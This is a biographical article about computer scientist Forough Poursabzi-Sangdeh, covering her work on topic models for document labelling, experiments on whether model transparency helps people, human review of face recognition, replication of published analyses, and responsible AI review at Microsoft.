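# Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh: career and research, from the University of Colorado Boulder to Microsoft

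## Education and doctoral research on helping people label documents (2008 to 2018)

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, whom Microsoft lists as Forough Poursabzi, is a computer scientist who studies how people use machine learning systems, mostly through experiments and interviews. Her best-known work, published in 2021, is a set of experiments with 3,800 participants. It found that showing people how a model works often did not help them use it and sometimes made them miss its mistakes. Much of the field had assumed that people would trust a model more, and use it better, if they could see inside it. She came to this subject through her doctorate, most of which she spent on a more practical question: how software can help a person sort a large pile of documents.

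According to her curriculum vitae, Poursabzi-Sangdeh studied for a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at the University of Tehran from 2008 to 2012 and a PhD in computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder from 2013 to 2018. Her PhD advisor was Jordan Boyd-Graber, a specialist in the computational analysis of text. She spent the summer of 2016 as an intern at Oracle Labs in Massachusetts, working on text classification with very few labelled examples, and the summer of 2017 at Microsoft Research in New York. After Boyd-Graber moved to the University of Maryland in 2017, Poursabzi-Sangdeh finished her PhD at Colorado, where Michael J. Paul directed the last year of her dissertation, *Design and Empirical Evaluation of Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018). She returned to Microsoft Research as a postdoctoral researcher from July 2018 to July 2020 and has worked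 at Microsoft since.

### Topic models and active learning

Suppose a tenants' association has collected four thousand letters from its members and wants to know what they complain about. Someone has to decide on categories and sort the letters into them. Some categories, such as damp and broken lifts, are obvious from the start, but others emerge only from reading. A few hundred letters may turn out to concern one change to the deposit rules, and anyone who started with a category called "money" will have to go back and split it.

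Machine learning can take over part of this work. A model, in this sense, is a rule that a computer fits to examples and then applies to new cases. Its features are the properties of each case that the rule uses, such as how often the word "mould" occurs in a letter. A label is the answer attached to a case, here the letter's category. Once a person has labelled some of the letters, a classifier (a model that predicts labels) can estimate the labels of the rest. But the person first needs a list of labels to choose from. Drawing up that list takes an overview of the whole collection, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Boyd-Graber and colleagues noted in *ALTO* (2016) that the effort involved is often hidden in repeated rounds of revising the guidelines for labellers.

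A topic model, a statistical method that finds recurring themes in a collection of unlabeled documents from the way words occur together, can supply the overview. The most common version, latent Dirichlet allocation, ignores word order. The user sets the number of topics, K, and the method estimates two sets of probabilities: φ(k,w), the probability of word w in topic k, and θ(d,k), the weight of topic k in document d. People read a topic through its most probable words. In a collection of bills from the US Congress, one topic included the words "metropolitan", "carrier", "rail", "freight" and "passenger", and a bill on the safety of motorcoaches ranked high in it. A person has to read the words and choose a name for the topic, such as "transport", because the method doesn't produce one.

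Active learning economises on the labelling itself. It is a training method in which the algorithm chooses which example a person should label next, usually the one whose label the current classifier can predict with least certainty. A standard measure of that uncertainty is entropy:

H(d) = −Σ P(y | d) log P(y | d)

Here P(y | d) is the classifier's probability that document d has label y, and the sum runs over all the labels. If the classifier gives a letter a probability of 50 per cent for "repairs" and 50 per cent for "rent", the letter's entropy is 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2). At 95 and 5 per cent, it is about 0.29 bits. The person is asked to label the first letter, since the classifier can already classify the second. The drawbacks for the tenants' association are that active learning needs a set of labels to start from and steers people towards the hardest documents.

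### ALTO

The student workshop paper *Speeding Document Annotation with Topic Models* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Boyd-Graber, 2015) proposed using topic models to cut the time needed to label documents. The full system, ALTO (Active Learning with Topic Overviews), followed a year later. Two more collaborators joined them for it. Leah Findlater of the University of Maryland brought expertise in human-computer interaction, and Kevin Seppi was a computer scientist at Brigham Young University.

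ALTO lists the topics one below another. Each topic shows its twenty most probable words, with more probable words in larger type, beside the titles of the twenty documents in which it is strongest. Users click a title to read the document, then create a new label, choose an existing one or skip the document. Once two documents have different labels, ALTO reorders the lists after every further label. It also scrolls to one recommended document and puts a red box around its title, but users can click on others. After ten labels, a logistic regression classifier begins to fill in labels for other documents, which users can approve or change.

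The recommendation combines the two methods. For each document ALTO multiplies the entropy by the weight of the document's main topic:

U(d) = H(d) × θ(d,k)

A document therefore scores high only if its label is uncertain and it is typical of its topic. ALTO first picks the topic whose documents have the highest median score, since a few outliers would distort the mean or the maximum, and then picks the highest-scoring document in that topic. Typicality is included to help the person labeling the document. An atypical document filed under transport might be very informative for the classifier, but the transport words and titles around it would be little help in choosing its label.

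The group began with simulations, using the documents' official sub-categories in place of a user's labels. Active learning alone made early gains and then fell behind both versions that used topics. But these simulations treated every document as equally easy to label, while active learning deliberately selects difficult ones. To see how the methods worked with real users, the group ran a human-subject experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to conditions and measure their behaviour. With random assignment, a difference in behaviour too large to be luck must come from the conditions.

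Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited forty freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, paid them fifteen dollars each and gave them up to forty minutes to label 5,558 congressional bills. Ten people worked with each of four versions of the interface. Two versions grouped the bills by topic and two showed the same number of titles in a plain list; within each pair, one recommended documents by active learning and the other at random. Congressional bills suited the purpose because political scientists had spent years agreeing on a scheme of twenty subject areas for them. The participants made up their own labels, and the group then measured how closely the resulting piles matched the official ones, on three scales from 0 to 1:

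- Purity finds the commonest official category under each of the user's labels and counts the share of all documents that fall into these majority categories. A user could reach a perfect score by giving every document its own label.
- The Rand index goes through every pair of documents and gives the share of pairs on which the user and the official scheme agree about whether the two belong together.
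- Normalised mutual information measures how much the user's label reveals about the official category. It is twice the information the two groupings share, divided by the sum of their entropies.

Each scale has a weakness, but a poor set of labels is unlikely to score well on all three.

By the end of the session, both aids had raised the scores on every scale, topics far more than active learning. For purity, the F statistic, which compares the variation between conditions with the variation among people within them, was 81.03 for the topic overview and 7.18 for active selection. Topics with random recommendations beat the plain list with active learning, and ALTO, which combined both aids, did best overall. Ten minutes in, however, the plain list with active learning had a mean normalised mutual information of 0.27, against 0.19 for ALTO, which was no better than the plain list with random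 recommendations. People needed time to explore the topics before benefiting from them, so someone with only ten minutes would do better without ALTO. This early result is less certain, because only normalised mutual information showed a statistically significant effect at that point and groups of ten are too small to reveal modest differences.

Participants given topics rated their frustration at 4.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 20, compared with 7.3 for those given the plain list. The groups did not differ significantly on the other five ratings, which included mental demand and effort.

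The group tested the labels separately, because documents can be sorted well under poor labels. Crowd workers read 200 of the bills and picked the best and worst label for each, choosing from one label per version of the interface and one generated by an algorithm. Labels from ALTO's users received the most "best" votes and the fewest "worst" votes. The automatic labels did at least as well as those from people who had used the plain list, which suggests that it is hard to invent good categories without an overview.

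One risk was that people would copy the topics and stop reading the documents. Participants created about two labels per topic (1.96 with random recommendations, 2.26 with active learning), so at least some of them divided topics further. A larger limitation is that the experiment measured how well untrained people could rediscover a scheme that experts had already agreed on, and the tenants' association has no such scheme. According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh's publication list, the job-listing company Snagajob adopted the tool's code.

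### Four ways of showing a topic

ALTO showed each topic as a set of words in different sizes. Other tools used other displays, and *Evaluating Visual Representations for Topic Understanding* (2017) was the first paper to compare them systematically. Alison Smith and Tak Yeon Lee of the University of Maryland were the first authors, and Boyd-Graber, Findlater and Seppi were again among the co-authors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh generated the automatic labels that served as a comparison.

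The researchers drew fifty topics from 7,156 *New York Times* articles of January 2007 and showed each topic in four displays, with five, ten or twenty words, which made twelve conditions. In the first phase, 589 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk wrote a short label and a sentence for each topic they saw, 3,212 pairs in all. In the second phase, other people saw the titles of the ten documents most closely tied to a topic and chose the best and worst of five labels, one from each display and one generated automatically. Each batch of tasks also contained a nonsense label of three random words, and the researchers threw out the batch if the person failed to mark that label as the worst.

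| Display | What people saw | Mean time to label, twenty words | Share of the 575 labels that contained a common phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Words in order of probability | 52.1 seconds | 22% |
| Word list with bars | The same list, with a bar for each word's probability | 60.7 seconds | 25% |
| Word cloud | Scattered words, sized by probability | 68.4 seconds | 24% |
| Network graph | Words in circles, with lines between those that often occur side by side | 77.9 seconds | 29% |

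The votes showed no significant difference in label quality among the four displays. With five words, the displays took about equally long, but with twenty, the plain list was significantly faster than the other three and the network graph significantly slower. Smith and colleagues therefore recommended the word list where time matters most. The network graph is useful when phrases matter, despite being slower, since its lines joined "jazz" to "singer" and "rock" to "band" in a music topic where the word cloud scattered them. Its users also wrote more labels with a term broader than any of the topic's own words. It works poorly for topics with very few words, and people who saw only five words in a network graph reported the lowest confidence of any group. The bars may help with muddled topics. Labels from that display won the most "best" votes, 99, among the quarter of topics whose words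 fitted together worst, though this came from a secondary analysis and is only suggestive. Word clouds had no clear strength, and words that land next to each other by chance can look like a phrase.

People preferred human-written labels to automatic ones, whichever display the human labelers had used. The algorithm took its labels from the titles of Wikipedia articles, and they were too long and too specific. For example, it produced "health care in the united states" where people preferred "health". It did better on topics with higher coherence, a score for how often a topic's words occur together in a reference text such as Wikipedia. For a coherent topic with the words "music", "band" and "songs", its label "music" received the most "best" votes. For a less coherent topic that began "death", "family" and "board", it produced "death of michael jackson". It would therefore be reasonable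 to have software label the coherent topics and people label the rest.

Language models have since changed both tasks. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025), from Boyd-Graber's group, reports a study with 120 participants. In the study, topics from GPT-4-era models were easier to read than word lists but often too generic for specialised collections. People did best when they supervised the model's suggestions in a tool that, like ALTO, used active learning. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) treats it as established that language models can label social science texts, and examines how far a researcher can trust each label.

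### The dissertation

The dissertation makes this work part of a larger argument about interpretability, or how well people can understand a model. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on data held out from training, but doctors, lawyers and social scientists want more than that before they rely on it. By 2018 a growing body of research offered them "interpretable" models, with no agreement on what the word meant or how to measure it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh argued that interpretability depends on how a model's design affects people, so it can't be judged from the model alone. Designers can change the number of features or decide whether to reveal a model's inner workings, and these choices may affect whether people can anticipate its predictions, whether they trust it and whether they catch its errors. Different users may care about different effects. Claims of interpretability therefore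 need to be tested in experiments with people, like those psychologists have long run on trust and advice. One part of the dissertation applies this approach to models that predict apartment prices, a project that grew out of the 2017 internship. The other applies it to tools for exploring documents, with ALTO as the main case.

The evidence for those tools is more mixed than the ALTO paper alone suggests. For a further study in her dissertation, Poursabzi-Sangdeh adapted ALTO's interface, added a search tool and asked twenty people three questions about grants from the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research. Some saw the grants arranged by topic and others saw a plain list, and she compared their answers with those of experts. The topic group was no faster, and its answers were no closer to the experts'. On one question the list group was significantly more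 precise, meaning that a larger share of the grants it picked were relevant. These results do not support a claim she made in a talk at Microsoft Research as a PhD candidate, *Design and Evaluation of Effective, Interactive, and Interpretable Machine Learning*. She said there that effective interaction with the machine leads to a better and faster understanding of documents.

A likely reason is that these participants started with a question. Topics help people who do not yet know what a collection contains, like the labellers of the congressional bills, but someone who knows what to look for can type it into a search box. Yet the participants reported that the topics had helped them answer, so the design would have seemed successful if it had been evaluated only by questionnaire.

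## Microsoft Research New York: experiments on whether people benefit from seeing how a model works (2017 to 2021)

Poursabzi-Sangdeh began the apartment-price project during her 2017 internship at Microsoft Research. Her supervisor was Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, a computer scientist who studies machine learning and the people who use it. They worked with Hanna Wallach, who works on machine learning and computational social science; Daniel Goldstein, a psychologist who studies decision-making; and Jake Hofman, a computational social scientist. The project produced a workshop paper in 2017 and a preprint in 2018. The final version, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), covered four experiments and appeared at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

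In the 2018 preprint *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues argued that interpretability is a latent property, one that nobody can set or measure directly. They therefore varied two of the design choices discussed in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's dissertation, the number of features and the visibility of the model's workings, and measured what people did. A change that helps people anticipate a model's predictions may not help them catch its mistakes, and may even hinder them, so calling a model "interpretable" isn't very informative without naming the behaviour in question.

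### One model shown in four ways

The team recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and asked them to estimate the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Participants saw eight features of each apartment: the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. They also saw a price predicted by a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results.

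The team randomly assigned each person to one of four presentations. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and its coefficients were either shown on the screen (clear) or hidden (black box). The researchers built the eight-feature model by adding six features to the two-feature model, keeping its coefficients for bathrooms and floor area. They then chose apartments for which the two models' predictions agreed after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments, with one exception described below.

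The two-feature model was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Both models worked well on ordinary apartments, explaining 82 per cent of the variation in prices. To see what people would do when a model was badly wrong, the team invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model adds $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and $726,000 for the floor area, then subtracts $260,000, which gives a prediction of $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the prediction would be $816,000. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, but a buyer would be unlikely to pay $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a home for one or two people.

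Before collecting data, the researchers pre-registered each experiment by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses. Pre-registration prevents researchers from finding a striking difference in the results and then claiming they had been looking for it. They predicted that people would find the clear two-feature model easiest to simulate, which means guessing its prediction before seeing it, and would follow it more closely than the eight-feature black box. For unusual apartments, they predicted only that the presentations would differ. Someone who understands a model might spot its errors more quickly, but might also be more willing to believe the model.

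### Easier to predict, no easier to use

Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants, including a fifth group that saw no model. Everyone practised on ten apartments and learned their true prices. For each of twelve more apartments, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. The two unusual apartments always came last, because earlier research had found that people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

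In line with the team's first prediction, simulation error (the gap between a person's guess at the model's prediction and the prediction itself) was smaller for the clear two-feature model than for the other presentations (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). Contrary to the team's second prediction, people's own estimates for ordinary apartments were about as far from the predictions of the clear two-feature model as from those of the eight-feature black box (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). The researchers had chosen the sample size to give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller one.

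For ordinary apartments, people who had a model made smaller errors than people without one but larger errors than the model itself, so on average they would have been more accurate if they had copied its predictions.

On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a clear model stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw a black box did (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The team had predicted a difference but not its direction, and many advocates of transparency would have expected the opposite. The apartment was invented, so there was no true price to compare estimates with. The evidence that the model's price was a mistake is the absurd arithmetic behind it and the lower estimates of people who had no model.

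The other unusual apartment was real. It had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and it sold for $649,000. It was the only apartment for which the two models' predictions weren't matched. The two-feature model predicted $1,190,000 and the eight-feature model about $1,100,000. The evidence against transparency is less consistent for this apartment. How far people's estimates were from the model's prediction didn't differ significantly across the four presentations. When the team compared the estimates with the actual price, a comparison it had no hypothesis about, people with clear models had made larger errors. People with no model did best.

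Participants might have deferred to the model because New York prices are unfamiliar to most Americans. For Experiment 2, the team divided the prices by ten to bring them near the US median and recruited 750 new people. It also pre-registered the direction of the effect, predicting that people with clear models would correct the model less on unusual apartments. They did so on the three-bathroom apartment (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001), and because the team had predicted the direction in advance, this is stronger evidence than the first experiment's result. The clear two-feature model was again the easiest to simulate, and people again followed it no more closely than the eight-feature black box.

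Some of the other findings are post hoc, meaning the team noticed them after looking at the data. In Experiment 1, people reported more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, though they followed the two equally. The difference in confidence was not significant in Experiment 2. In both experiments, the people who saw the clear eight-feature model, which put the most information on the screen, were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from them and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

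### Weight of advice

The distance between a person's final estimate and the model's prediction is an imperfect measure of influence, because someone may have agreed with the model from the start. Experiment 3, with 1,000 recruits and the original New York prices, used a measure from research on advice-taking. Weight of advice is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the model's prediction that the person then moves:

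weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction. Suppose a woman first values an apartment at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000. She has moved $200,000 toward a prediction that was $400,000 away, so her weight of advice is 0.5. A man who starts and stays at $1,000,000 ends up just as close to the prediction, but his weight of advice is 0.

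The first estimates had to be free of the model's influence. In a pilot, people who saw the clear two-feature model gave first estimates close to its predictions before seeing them, probably because they had learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot from earlier apartments. In the full experiment, participants therefore valued all twelve apartments before they heard that a model existed.

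Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205). However, that pre-registered comparison varies both transparency and the number of features. The paper's appendix pools the two- and eight-feature versions and reports a significant effect of transparency on weight of advice (F = 10.47, p = 0.001), and the signs of the reported statistics imply that people gave the clear models more weight. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that transparency has no influence on how far people follow a model. A fifth group saw the black box's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and followed them about as closely as others followed the "Model".

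Experiment 3 also did not reproduce the harm from transparency. On both unusual apartments, people with clear models corrected the price about as much as people with black-box models (p = 0.337 and p = 0.847).

### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two conjectures to reconcile these results. The first was information overload. A screen full of coefficients may keep people from noticing that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom, whereas participants in Experiment 3 had looked at every apartment before any coefficients appeared. The second was anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants gave their final estimates with their own guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who understood the clear model had correctly guessed that its prediction would be very high,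 and that guess may have drawn their estimates upwards. In Experiment 3, participants saw their own first valuation instead.

Experiment 4, with 800 participants, removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a red message above each unusual apartment, pointing out its odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. The experiment included the three-bathroom apartment again, along with an even stranger one that had three bathrooms in 350 square feet and that the model priced at $1,140,000.

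Among people who didn't see the message, those with the clear model again corrected less than those with the black box on both apartments (t(393) = −3.65 and t(395) = −3.51, both p < 0.001). Nobody had guessed the model's prediction beforehand, so anchoring on such a guess can't explain the difference. The message led people to correct the prices more, and among those who saw it, corrections did not differ significantly between the clear model and the black box (p = 0.996 for the 726-square-foot apartment and p = 0.101 for the smaller one).

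These pre-registered tests show that a warning can offset the harm. They support information overload as the explanation less directly, because the team didn't measure what people noticed or how burdened they felt. A participant might have noticed the three bathrooms, followed the sum on the screen and taken it as a good reason for the price. A message telling her to consider the unusual layout would have helped her too.

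Based on the results, the researchers suggested that software could warn users about unusual cases, perhaps with a second model trained to detect them. It could also ask users for their own judgement before showing a prediction, and hide the model's workings until they ask to see them. The researchers left testing these ideas to later work. Warning users would be harder in practice than in Experiment 4, where the researchers knew which apartments were strange because they had invented them. A real detector would miss some unusual cases and raise false alarms on ordinary ones.

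Poursabzi-Sangdeh presented the work to practitioners well before the CHI paper. She lists talks at MLconf in San Francisco in November 2018, the O'Reilly Artificial Intelligence Conference in New York in April 2019 and a meetup for women in data science that May. Code and data to reproduce the paper's figures and statistical tests are public on GitHub under her user name, Foroughp.

### Limits, and the case for transparency

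All four experiments tested laypeople on one task with one kind of model. The researchers chose laypeople because they are a large group who may use such models or be affected by them, but accepted that doctors, judges or data scientists might behave differently. They also noted that people with the two-feature version could see six facts that it ignored, and may have thought it crude, while the eight-feature version subtracted money for additional rooms to correct statistically for their overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and this could easily look like an error. They argued that, whatever the reason, the simpler and more transparent model had not led to better decisions.

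Expertise doesn't guarantee a better result. For *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues asked 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, to review cases with a model's risk score, and collected 3,735 reviews. In most reviews, people also saw a chart of Shapley values, which show how much each feature raised or lowered the score. The team tried eight ways of calculating these values. None reliably made people's decisions more accurate, but several made people more confident in their decisions.

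Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not conclude that models should be opaque. Policymakers may need to check that a model used in court doesn't rely on race or on a stand-in for it. Field workers benefit from a rule they can work out in their heads, and the clear two-feature model was the easiest for participants to predict. People may also be more willing to adopt a simple model, which would matter because participants priced ordinary apartments better with any of the four presentations than with no model. Transparency also helps developers find faults. The researchers themselves knew that a third bathroom would cause the model to misprice an apartment because they could read its coefficients. The experiments tested only the pricing of single apartments, which is a different task from looking for errors across a whole model.

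### Explanations from language models

A language model typically gives reasons for its answer in fluent prose. These reasons are meant to justify the answer and may not describe how the model reached it, whereas coefficients are what a model actually uses to compute its prediction. In both cases, the hope is that people who see more than the answer will catch more mistakes.

Vaughan returned to the question with other collaborators in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In a pre-registered experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictitious assistant that was wrong half the time. When the assistant gave only an answer, people agreed with 67.2 per cent of its correct answers and 78.2 per cent of its wrong ones. The wrong answers were more popular because the team had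 picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept both kinds of answer, raising agreement to 78.2 per cent for correct answers and 82.8 per cent for wrong ones.

Like the apartment experiments, this result suggests that showing people more can make them worse at rejecting a mistake. But explanations also led people to follow correct answers more often, which the clear two-feature model had not done. Overload is also a less plausible cause here, since people rated the explained answers as better justified and more useful. Adding links to sources to an answer without an explanation did help, cutting agreement with wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as when the assistant said that Brazil has over two-thirds of South America's population and then gave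 figures of 213 million out of 430 million. Like the red message about the bathrooms, a contradiction gives people a specific reason to doubt the case in front of them.

Arguments on both sides might provide such a reason by design. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them to solve, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. People accepted 54.2 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw only the solution, 58.0 per cent when they also saw an argument for it, and 46.9 per cent when they saw arguments for and against. With 25 people in each condition, these differences could be due to chance. The researchers also conclude that reasoning traces, the text some models generate before answering, raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct.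 In their data, however, acceptance rose only for correct answers and was almost unchanged for wrong ones, at 54.0 per cent.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrary result. Participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answers found the right one 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.5 per cent for people who also saw its explanations. Those who saw explanations also accepted more of the model's correct answers, and their overall accuracy reached 72.5 per cent, higher than the model's. Explanations did not produce a similar gain on visual puzzles, where people had to infer the missing panel of a pattern. Each condition had only 20 people, but the improvement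 on the logic questions was large and statistically significant.

The difference may depend on what people can check. A logic question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, so someone who reads a bad explanation closely may find the faulty step. In the apartment experiments, people could use the coefficients to check the model's arithmetic, which was correct, but not to check whether a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment was worth $350,000.

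## From research to responsible AI practice at Microsoft (2019 to 2023)

The apartment-price experiments tested the common assumption that people use a model better if they can see how it works. In shorter papers from her postdoctoral years, Poursabzi-Sangdeh examined two other assumptions: that a person checking face recognition software will catch its errors, and that readers can rely on a published data analysis.

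### Human review of face recognition

By 2020 phone makers, airlines and US police forces were using face recognition, and researchers had found that such technologies worked better for some demographic groups than for others. Companies published principles for its use, commonly recommending a "human in the loop", a person who oversees the software's decisions. In *A Human in the Loop is Not Enough* (2020), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Samira Samadi, Vaughan and Wallach objected that there was little evidence that such oversight makes a system fairer or more accountable. Samadi had studied fairness in algorithms as a doctoral student at Georgia Tech.

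Their example is a building with a camera at the entrance. When a woman arrives, software compares her picture with stored photographs of everyone who may enter and gives each pair a similarity score. If any score exceeds a preset threshold, the door opens. Otherwise, a guard decides whether to let her in. The guard can admit an employee whom the software failed to recognise, but he may also admit people it rightly refused, and he never reviews a stranger it wrongly matched. Psychologists have found that people recognise faces of their own race better than those of other races, so adding a guard might make the system less fair. The researchers said that nobody could predict the effect without testing it.

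The best test would observe a real entrance over a long period, but that would be slow and expensive and could harm the people passing through. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors therefore called for controlled experiments in simulated settings first, and described four obstacles. Suitable photographs are scarce. Researchers often use pictures of celebrities or politicians, while a real system compares a well-lit portrait with a poor image from a door camera. Students and crowd workers lack a guard's training. They also have less at stake, since a guard who makes a mistake could lose his job or be put in danger. Finally, companies publish few of their interfaces, so researchers must design their own and decide, for example, whether to display the similarity score. The team had found in its own research that even minor changes to the interface affected what participants did.

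The team never published one experiment from that research. According to Georgia Tech's *Facial Recognition Software Needs Human Subject Experiments* (2020), Samadi trained 300 Mechanical Turk workers to compare faces and assess the software, then showed them pairs of images with the software's scores. She expected to find bias related to skin colour, but the results looked very different. The researchers couldn't tell whether participants had misunderstood the task or behaved in a biased way. The 2020 paper argues for gathering evidence on how well human review works but provides none, since it reports no results from the experiment.

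In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) asked people to match faces with help from a simulated facial recognition system. The help improved their accuracy, but they still did worse than the system alone, as people had when pricing ordinary apartments in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's study. The face matchers overruled many of the system's correct decisions. They also often failed to correct its errors, even when it was wrong only on the pairs that people found easiest.

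People may miss errors partly because they compare faces much as the software does. The University of Notre Dame's Lucy Family Institute, in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, reports that people and AI usually rate the similarity of faces in the same way. If the software confuses two people, they may well also look alike to the police officer who has to confirm the match. But this can't explain the errors that Carragher and Hancock's participants missed on easy pairs, where deference to the system seems a likelier cause.

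### Data analysis replications

Hofman, Goldstein, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Siddhartha Sen, another Microsoft researcher, proposed a way to check published research in a 2020 workshop paper. They expanded the paper the following year, with students among the co-authors, as *Expanding the scope of reproducibility research through data analysis replications* (Hofman, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). In a data analysis replication, someone reanalyzes a study's original data with new code, written from the paper's description of its methods. This is harder than rerunning the original code but much easier than repeating an experiment with new participants. It also works for non-experimental studies, such as those based on government records. Since established researchers gain little from such work, the group suggested giving it to undergraduates as coursework.

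They tried the idea in 2019 at Microsoft Research's Data Science Summer School, where Poursabzi-Sangdeh was a research mentor to eight undergraduates from New York. After four weeks of classes, the students spent four weeks on economist Roland Fryer's widely read paper about racial differences in police use of force. They expected the replication to take a few days, but it took several weeks.

The students first had trouble matching Fryer's counts. They found 4,982,825 records of police stops in New York, exactly 100 fewer than he did. In a national survey about contact with the police, they found 409,678 responses where he had about 426,000. The raw files contained ages above 200 and people whose race was listed as "male", and the paper didn't explain how to clean them. It also didn't mention that Fryer had classed "White Hispanic" people as Hispanic but "Black Hispanic" people as Black.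 His code, which the team obtained later, accounted for nearly all of the gap in the survey. The 1999 survey had asked about traffic stops and other stops separately, and Fryer had counted them separately.

The students' estimates differed slightly from Fryer's but supported his main finding that police were more likely to use force against Black and Hispanic civilians, even after adjusting for the circumstances of the stop. They also found that he had misstated the size of the difference by treating a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Police used force in 15.3 per cent of stops of white civilians, which gives odds of 0.153 / 0.847, or about 0.18. Before any adjustment, the odds for Black civilians were 1.534 times as high, or about 0.28, and Fryer had written that Black civilians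 were 53 per cent more likely to experience force. The students calculated that the probability for Black civilians was 21.8 per cent, which is 42 per cent higher than for white civilians. Several major news outlets had quoted the 53 per cent figure.

Someone who had only rerun Fryer's code might have reproduced his figures without noticing the problem. Hofman and colleagues also recommended that researchers save their data and results after each stage of an analysis, so others can check each stage separately. The same year, students on a course at Columbia University attempted ten more replications. They reproduced many of the results they tested, at least in general terms, and only one group clearly introduced an error of its own.

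In spring 2020, the pandemic led Poursabzi-Sangdeh to more practical work. She and other current and former members of Microsoft's research group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics wrote guidelines for colleagues who wanted to build technology in response to COVID-19, later published as *Responsible Computing During COVID-19 and Beyond* (Barocas, Biega and colleagues, 2021). They advised developers to ask first whether a project was worth pursuing, and to plan how it would end, because a contact-tracing system could remain in use after the emergency.

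### Aether and sensitive uses

In July 2020 Poursabzi-Sangdeh became a Senior Program Manager in Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory body on AI ethics and effects in engineering and research. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, founded Aether in 2016, according to *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website. Its working groups bring together experts from across the company to study new problems and write guidance. In 2019 Aether helped set up the Office of Responsible AI, which took over several of Aether's functions and now manages the company's rules for developing AI. By the time Poursabzi-Sangdeh joined, the office ran the company's responsible AI programme, with Aether as an adviser. Microsoft's senior leadership makes the final decision on the most sensitive and novel cases.

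One of the functions that moved to the new office was the review of "sensitive uses". An Aether working group had proposed the criteria in 2017. A product needs review if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any of the following:

- causing serious physical or psychological injury;
- affecting someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, a job or healthcare;
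- restricting someone's human rights, such as privacy or freedom of assembly.

These criteria concern what people do with a system, so the same software may need review in one setting and not in another.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated training page, describes how a case passes through review. An employee who thinks a project meets one of the criteria reports it through a central tool to a "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague who promotes the company's AI policies within a division. The Champ works with the Office of Responsible AI and the project team to gather the facts, assess how the system could affect people and look for guidance from earlier cases. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group. The hardest cases can go to the main Aether Committee and then to senior leadership. Finally,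 the Champ and the office advise the project team, which may have to add technical safeguards, train users, narrow the project or abandon it.

The training page describes one case that went through these stages. A law enforcement agency wanted face recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The working group refused to support the traffic stops because the technology was not mature enough to prevent harm when it made mistakes, and the agency dropped the idea. Microsoft agreed to build a trial version for the prisons, but required human control over the system, staff training and another consultation before any wider use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors had wanted researchers to test human control as a safeguard, and Microsoft's account includes no test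 of how well prison staff caught the software's errors.

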